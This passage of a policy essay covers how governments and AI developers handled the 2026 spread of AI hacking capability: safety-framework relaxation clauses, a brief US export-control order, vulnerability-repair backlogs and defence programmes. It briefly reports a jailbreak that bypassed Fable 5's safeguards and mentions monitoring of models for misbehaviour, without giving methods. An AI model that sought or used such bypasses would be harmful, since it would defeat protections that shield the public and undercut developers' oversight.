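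A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has no relaxation clause. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but the company still decides what level is acceptable. The threshold for severe harm is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI reviews the document at least once a year.

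Anthropic has gone further by basing its policy partly on what competitors do. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, but the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

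Anthropic may therefore justify a model partly by citing the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it relies heavily on that argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must both approve. Anthropic must also publish how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation.

Anthropic does promise to delay its most advanced models in some circumstances. One is when it has a clear lead. Another is when every competitor with a similar model has strong protections, which Anthropic promises to match. Neither promise applies if even one competitor at the same level lacks strong protections, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. These promises cover models that can automate AI research. The policy also sets thresholds for chemical and biological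 weapons and for sabotage by AI systems, but it has none for hacking, the ability that spread in 2026, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without one.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in its February 2025 framework. It recommended some protections for the industry as a whole, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. The company also says that it applies protections before a model reaches a danger threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added a set of "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains.

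### One release as the excuse for the next

These clauses have an obvious attraction. Once anyone can download a capability, refusing it to paying customers protects few people and inconveniences many.

Critics worry about what happens when several companies reason this way. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark and others objected to OpenAI's clause. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on to make important decisions.

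The arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose each release raises the total risk by 5%, and each developer considers 5% too little to matter. After ten releases, the total has risen by 63%. OpenAI's first condition doesn't prevent this, because it measures the risk added by OpenAI's own change from a starting point that already includes the rival's release. A limit on the total increase since a fixed date would work better, much as OpenAI's 2021 baseline keeps its biological threshold from drifting.

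The clauses also let a company drop a safeguard without requiring it to put the freed resources into other protections. The company can keep the savings, whereas a health authority that stops tracing contacts can give the tracers other work. OpenAI's framework does call for the company to contribute to better cyberdefence once a model reaches the "High" hacking threshold, but this duty doesn't grow if the company relaxes its safeguards.

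### Eighteen days of export controls

The US government tried to contain a dangerous AI capability by order in June 2026. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, which was based on Mythos 5 but had safeguards to block that model's hacking abilities. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

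Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company called the jailbreak narrow and said the same technique would get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, none of which the order covered.

The government published no condition for ending the restriction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) urged it to explain what the threat was and what steps would resolve it. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction, and Anthropic said these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to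 a small group of partners. The exemption is the best clue to the government's condition, which seems to have been that defenders should get access before everyone else.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That gave the trusted partners four days, much less than software companies usually need to fix even one known flaw. If the aim was to let defenders prepare, the government ended the requirement far too early.

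The order made some sense because Fable 5 was a closed model, the only kind that a government can have withdrawn and later restored. Even though Anthropic had made it available to hundreds of millions of people, a short pause while somebody tested a jailbreak was reasonable. But nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order restricted British hospitals as well as foreign spies, and would have left American criminals with access if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written. It also did nothing about open weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days into the ban, and a security researcher told Axios that restricting American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate new threats.

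The legal basis was uncertain too. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely isn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. A customer with staff in Canada sued. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says the process should be set out in law and be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

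In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say an extraordinary intervention has three features: it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not doing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order had all three. Kapoor and Narayanan think each feature calls for stronger justification, which makes the lack of published reasons for the order harder to defend.

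### The plan to monitor open weights

The US had considered a more orderly approach two years earlier. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to restrict open weights then or to rule out restrictions later. It proposed that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with indicators and thresholds set in advance, and act if the evidence crossed those thresholds, for example by restricting access to weights.

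This sequence was right for deciding whether to start containment, but it had no step for deciding that containment had failed. It also depended on being able to restrict the developers concerned, and an American restriction would not have bound Z.ai.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open-weight models. CAISI now does some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about 20 days after the weights came out, but no threshold in it required anyone to act. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary way for companies to work with the government on releases of closed models. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days later.

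| Mechanism | What sets it off | Action | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO emergency | Criteria in a treaty | Raise the alarm and issue recommendations | Director-General | Every three months |
| OpenAI's clause | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | None set |
| Anthropic's policy | High risk across the industry, partly from rivals | Go ahead with a model | Board and Trust | Risk reports every three to six months |
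| Commerce order | A reported jailbreak, with no public threshold | Require a licence | Commerce Secretary | None published |
| NTIA proposal | Indicators still to be developed | Restrict weights, or other measures | No named official | Continuous monitoring |

### Nobody can declare that a capability has spread

None of the AI mechanisms in the table triggers a shift from containment to defence. CAISI and AISI can measure a capability, but they can't direct a hospital's budget or a software company's engineers. Commerce can restrict American companies, and developers control their own safeguards. No institution has the authority to declare that a specific capability is beyond containment and redirect resources in response.

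The gap is hard to fill because AI developers pay for most of the containment, while hospitals, water companies and software maintainers pay for most of the defence. A developer that drops a useless safeguard has no particular reason to fund a hospital's backups, and the hospital may not hear that anything has changed. A health department, by contrast, funds both its contact tracers and much of its protection for the frail, so it bears the cost of keeping staff in the wrong job.

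### Who gains from which answer

Developers can gain financially whether or not a capability is judged to have spread too far to contain. Safeguards are expensive, so a company that pays for them gains if everyone agrees that a capability has already spread. OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models, introduced mainly to catch misbehaviour by the models themselves, adds about 20% to the computing they need, according to Constantin. But a company that sells closed models also gains if a government decides that open weights are too dangerous to allow.

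In June, Anthropic defended itself by saying that other public models could do the same, which was in effect a claim that the capability had spread. It had just filed to sell shares to the public, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. The claim may well have been correct, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI will favour defenders for a brief "defender's window", and that governments should give them advanced AI. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in it because it sells advanced AI.

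Governments aren't neutral either. They find it easier to impose restrictions than to build better defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions are "morally satisfying" because they burden the companies that create the risk. Some observers suspected that the June order was political. The administration had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and several of its technology advisers had publicly attacked the company. An intelligence agency that uses hacking models may also prefer that few others have them.

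It would help to separate measurement from decision, as WHO does with its committee. Testing institutes could publish whether a model has reached a stated level, and a minister who disagreed would have to explain why. The institutes would need guaranteed access to closed models, because a tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its findings.

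## Where should people and money go after the switch?

Once a government decides to stop containing a capability, it can move the people and money used for containment to other work. Health services have done this often enough to have a routine for it. There is no such routine for AI hacking, and much of the effort in 2026 went into finding software flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

### What health services stop, keep and start

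When containment ends, a health service stops the work that makes sense only if staff can find nearly every case. Tracers stop phoning each patient's contacts, and healthy people who met a patient no longer have to quarantine. Laboratories stop confirming every infection, as in the UK in July 2009, and doctors treat people based on their symptoms. The tests, beds and staff go to the patients most likely to die. Rwanda reserved its tests for people who were severely ill or at high risk, and Daegu moved mild cases out of its hospitals to make room for serious ones.

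Some of the old work continues on a smaller scale. People who know they are infected still isolate, and staff still investigate outbreaks in places such as care homes, where one infection can lead to many deaths. The health service tests a sample, usually patients at a fixed set of clinics, instead of counting every case, and this is enough to show whether the epidemic is growing.

WHO Europe's *Strengthening and adjusting public health measures throughout the COVID-19 transition phases* (2020) has useful advice on doing two jobs with one workforce. The jobs, which it called "tracks", were caring for COVID-19 patients and providing the ordinary care that the pandemic had displaced, such as routine vaccinations. The advice was for a different moment, when European countries were preparing to relax their lockdowns and WHO Europe wanted them to expand contact tracing as they did so.

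It advised managers to watch both tracks on one dashboard, including deaths from other conditions. It also recommended a national pool of staff, ventilators and protective equipment, with an agreed procedure for sending them wherever an outbreak started. It said countries should relax restrictions step by step, wait about two weeks to see the effect, and be ready to reimpose them.

Most of this also applies to hacking. The ordinary track would be the routine maintenance that people neglect while they deal with a flood of AI-generated reports. A national pool could provide specialists to help organisations recover from attacks, since a small hospital can't employ its own. But a two-week wait would be too short, because software fixes take months to reach most users.

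CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has made a change much like ending case-by-case testing. It had published a weekly list of newly disclosed software flaws since 2004, but decided to stop at the end of September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). In July it had told federal agencies to set repair deadlines based on risk factors, including whether a system is reachable from the internet and whether attackers could automate the attack. CISA loses less information than a health service that stops testing, because public databases still record the flaws.

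### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and remedying the damage. An authority can use this division to check whether it has put its whole budget into just one of the three.

Avoidance can work by threatening attackers with punishment, and for cyberattacks Bernardi and colleagues suggest international justice agreements and better detection of intrusions. But the threat of punishment does little to deter criminals in countries that won't extradite them. Giving attackers less to attack is more promising. A hospital can disconnect machines that don't need the internet, and a software project can remove features that hardly anyone uses. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports opportunities of this kind in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher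 Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works". Removing a feature also removes its undiscovered flaws, whereas an ordinary repair fixes only one flaw.

Defence includes updating software, requiring a second login check and dividing networks into separate parts. Bernardi and colleagues add AI tools for defenders and networks for sharing information about attacks. Most of the programmes that governments and companies announced in 2026 fall into this category.

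Remedies for harm include compensation schemes, spare capacity in critical infrastructure, and plans for rapid repair. A hospital might keep offline backups, practise working on paper, and arrange for a neighbouring hospital to take its ambulances. Such measures stay useful as models improve, but few of the 2026 programmes seem to concentrate on them, so a government with money to reallocate should consider them early.

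### Where the work gets stuck

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it, fix it and get the fix installed, so more money for one step achieves little if another step is holding up the work.

Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for the open-source flaws its models find through Project Glasswing and other work. These are the totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
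| Possible flaws that outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had repaired | 629 |
| Repairs that users had installed | Unknown |

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes in the same public records. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Garrity counted only entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic also counts repairs that maintainers released without replying to the report.

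Anthropic's figure seems the better measure of repair, since a repair protects users whether or not anyone answers an email. Garrity also compares his 217 with all 37,966 findings, most of which nobody has checked. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so neither is neutral. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had repaired only one in eight of the reported flaws.

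The backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had repaired 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over about the next five months, reports arrived at about 650 a month and maintainers repaired about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to repair the remaining 4,458, even if no more were reported.

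That estimate is too high, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some of them are wrong. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they published. They confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. If half of the unchecked reports are wrong, the rest would still take more than two years.

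Repairs may not have slowed as much as VulnCheck suggests. Its count of repairs rose by only 15 between early September and November, but by November it included only about a third of the repairs Anthropic knew of. The figures also leave out commercial software, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair flaws in their own products without reporting them to Anthropic's ledger.

The scarce resource is people's time. Anthropic wrote in May that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy fixes. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

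Money spent on checking may therefore do more good than money spent on searching. KIberblick runs a small AI search and confirms every flaw with a reproducible proof before reporting it. Maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. That rate is far higher than Anthropic's, but a small programme can choose responsive projects, and nobody else has audited the figure.

### Which flaws to repair first

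Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, so the order of repair matters nearly as much as the speed. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) advises companies to rank flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed the affected system is, and how far the damage could spread. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The others may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have repaired some of them in time.

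The model's own severity ratings are a poor guide. KIberblick cites an evaluation in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. A volunteer who trusted the model's ratings would have almost no way to choose among the flaws. For this reason, CISA's move from prioritizing flaws by severity to prioritizing them by risk looks right.

### Repairs that nobody has installed

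The rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to install fixes for flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days for other flaws (described in Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data are from February 2026, before the strongest hacking models came out, and organisations may have become faster since.

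Estimates of how soon attackers exploit a disclosed flaw differ widely. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. In that sample, 23% entered the catalogue within a week of publication, and 47% took more than a year.

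Heaton's figure probably overstates the time to the first attack, because CISA began the catalogue in 2021 and added many older flaws to it, and because confirmation can come well after attackers start. But both estimates support installing repairs faster. Most organisations install them about 80 days too late if Rapid7 is right, and if Heaton is right, many victims could have protected themselves with an update that had been available for months.

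### Finding, fixing or installing

This example shows how to compare the three uses of money. Its numbers are invented unless stated otherwise. Each month researchers report 100 serious flaws in some widely used software, and its maintainers repair 20. Only 30% of the organisations that use the software install each repair before attackers strike. If one unit of protection means every organisation is safe from one flaw, monthly protection is 20 × 0.3 = 6 units.

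An authority can pay for ten more people. If these people look for flaws, reports rise but the maintainers still repair 20, so nothing improves. If they write repairs, they add about 20 a month, assuming that one person can fix a serious flaw in two weeks, the average time eWeek reports. If they help organisations install updates, the share that installs them in time rises to 60%.

Attackers also use old flaws that already have a fix. The last column adds 20 of these a month, roughly in line with Heaton's finding that nearly half of exploited flaws were more than a year old.

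| Where the ten people work | New repairs a month | Installed in time | Protection, new flaws only | Protection with 20 old flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 20 | 30% | 6 | 12 |
| Finding | 20 | 30% | 6 | 12 |
| Fixing | 40 | 30% | 12 | 18 |
| Installing | 20 | 60% | 12 | 24 |
| Five fixing, five installing | 30 | 45% | 13.5 | 22.5 |

If only new flaws count, dividing the team works best, because each repair is worth more when more people install it. If old flaws count too, installation works best, because one visit to a hospital can deal with years of missed updates. This second result depends on how persuasive the ten people are. If they raised the share only from 30% to 40%, installing would give 16 and fixing would be better, at 18.

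Finding more vulnerabilities adds nothing here because the maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. It would still be worth paying people to look for them in software that nobody has examined, or where maintainers have time to spare. An authority should therefore measure the backlog of each important project before deciding whether to fund a search.

### Who is left exposed

Volunteers maintain much of the software that companies and governments depend on. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the private security mailing list for its core "almost entirely unmanageable" because many people were using the same AI tools and reporting the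 same flaws. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had already stopped paying for reports in January because so many were worthless. He now values AI tools for finding flaws, but good reports also take time to handle.

AI can write repairs too, but a maintainer still has to review them. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that coding tools are adding to this work while many projects lack reliable funding.

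Small organisations, by contrast, have nobody whose job is to install updates. They used to have some protection because attacking them was hardly worth the effort. Moody's analysts think AI could make small and medium-sized companies more profitable targets by lowering the cost of an attack.

Even hospitals with enough staff to install updates have to test them first, because an update that breaks a scanner or a records system can harm patients. Some equipment can't be updated because the manufacturer has closed or no longer supports it. More money for repairs won't help its owners, who have to disconnect it, put it on a separate network, or replace it. Disconnecting can work on a large scale. In France, the number of internet-exposed controllers made by Danfoss, a maker of refrigeration and heating equipment, fell by 71% after a cyberattack, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

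### The programmes of 2026

Companies and governments started at least six programmes in 2026 to speed up repair. Most help the people who write software, and only a few reach the people who run it.

| Programme | Start | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | May | Repairs for open-source packages | Designed around Red Hat's business customers |
| Athena (Chainguard and about two dozen companies) | June | Merges duplicate reports and writes repairs | Maintainers still have to review them |
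| Akrites (Linux Foundation) | June | A shared response team and a standard way to report flaws | Doesn't install updates for users |
| Gold Eagle (US government) | July | Collects and ranks reports, and coordinates repair | Can't order a company to fix anything |
| Anthropic's open-source fund | August | $35 million in credits | Credits don't pay salaries |
| Project Lifeline 250 (US government) | October | Free cybersecurity help for rural hospitals | A pilot in South Carolina |

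Athena has published the most useful evidence of capacity. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The patch count is more than three times the number of repairs on Anthropic's dashboard in November, but writing a patch is easier than getting a maintainer to accept and release it. Athena also combines reports into batches, which addresses Torvalds's complaint about duplicates.

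Akrites has the broadest support. Its *Open Letter* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and JPMorganChase among its backers, and concedes that maintainers can't patch fast enough to keep up. Lightwell appears to have the most money, with $5 billion in backing. OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) reports that several large companies also promised steady funding in September for package registries, the public libraries from which programmers download shared code.

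Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes the money as credits. Credits can pay for a model to search code or draft repairs, but there are too few people to check the results. The same sum in cash would pay 175 engineers $200,000 each for a year. If each repaired two serious flaws a month, they could clear Anthropic's reported backlog in 13 months. This estimate is optimistic, because new engineers would first have to learn each project and earn its maintainers' trust.

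Gold Eagle's goals exceed its powers. The White House promised to receive and patch flaws at unprecedented speed, but the programme mainly coordinates, and by mid-July the government hadn't said which agency would run it day to day (SC Media, 2026, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*). Experts considered the promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). A shared ranking alone would be valuable, because severity ratings sort the flaws poorly.

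Project Lifeline 250 comes closest to addressing the installation problem. The White House's cyber office and the US health department launched it on 26 October to protect rural hospitals, and they hope to learn how to do the same across the country (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). It extends a model first used for Texas water systems, in which the government connects vulnerable operators with companies willing to help (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*). The project started about two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out and covers one state. By the reasoning in the worked example, it should grow faster than the programmes that search for flaws.

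### What containment to keep

The switch covers one fixed level of ability, so work to contain higher levels continues. For hacking, the level already public is roughly that of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Containment work | At the level already public | At higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading developers to keep weights private | Stop | Keep |
| Investigating attempts to copy closed models | Stop | Keep |
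| Refusing hacking requests | Relax for verified defenders | Keep |
| Watching accounts for signs of crime | Keep | Keep |
| Testing new open-weight models | A brief check | Keep |

Bernardi and colleagues give a good reason to shift containment to more advanced AI like this. Restricting whichever systems are well ahead of the rest may stay practical for longer than restricting every system above a fixed capability level, because only a few companies are ever that far ahead.

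Defenders can sometimes benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 and see the results, but not use the model directly, The Next Web reported. Such scanning helps companies that could never have joined Glasswing. The provider still needs to check its customers, because a criminal could submit somebody else's open-source code and receive a list of its flaws. In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing and its programme for verified security workers into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

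Safeguards on closed services matter less once people can download a comparable model, but they still do some good. Running a large open-weight model takes hardware and skill, and some criminals prefer the convenience of a closed service. One such criminal used two closed services to break into at least 14 companies, and his provider could see what he asked for. Account monitoring therefore remains worthwhile, but blanket refusals mostly obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face found when American models wouldn't help it investigate a break-in.

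Tracking new releases is like testing patients at a few clinics. A small team can run the leading open-weight models through a fixed set of tasks slightly harder than those public models can already do. One such task is attacking a current version of Chrome, which GLM-5.3 failed to do in Epoch AI's experiment. The team should ask for access before the weights are released. The British and American institutes got early access to Kimi K3, but the American assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared about 20 days after release.

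Decisions about one capability don't carry over to other dangers from the same model. A government that has given up on containing AI's ability to build software exploits should still protect models that could help with biological weapons, and keep controls on materials, such as screening DNA synthesis orders.

### Does preparing for spread weaken the will to prevent it?

A government that has paid for defences may feel less need to restrict anything, and a company may find it easier to justify a release. People had the same argument about climate policy. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore, then a US senator, called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness".

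Adaptation doesn't seem to have displaced efforts to cut emissions after it gained acceptance. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, which leaves most of the money for cutting emissions. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much governments would have spent on cutting emissions if adaptation had remained unpopular.

The COVID-19 record suggests that a government needs good defences to judge containment on its merits. Without them, it has to insist that containment is working. South Korea prepared its hospitals while it continued contact tracing. China neglected preparation and became more committed to containment, because it had no safe way to stop.

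The worry about companies is better founded. The framework by Tse and colleagues lets a developer consider society's resilience when deciding whether to release a model. That is sensible if the defences exist, but a developer could cite Gold Eagle or Lifeline 250 as though every hospital already had the protection they are meant to provide. Regulators should accept only measurements, such as the share of hospitals that have restored their records from a backup in a test, or the median time to install an urgent update.

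Containment and defense don't compete much for money or staff, because AI companies pay for most containment and the people who would secure a hospital's network seldom have the skills to investigate copied models. Where both rely on public money, a government can give containment of higher capability levels its own budget. A separate budget matters most for biological weapons, where a loss of resolve could shorten the delay that containment provides by years, rather than the few months at stake in hacking.
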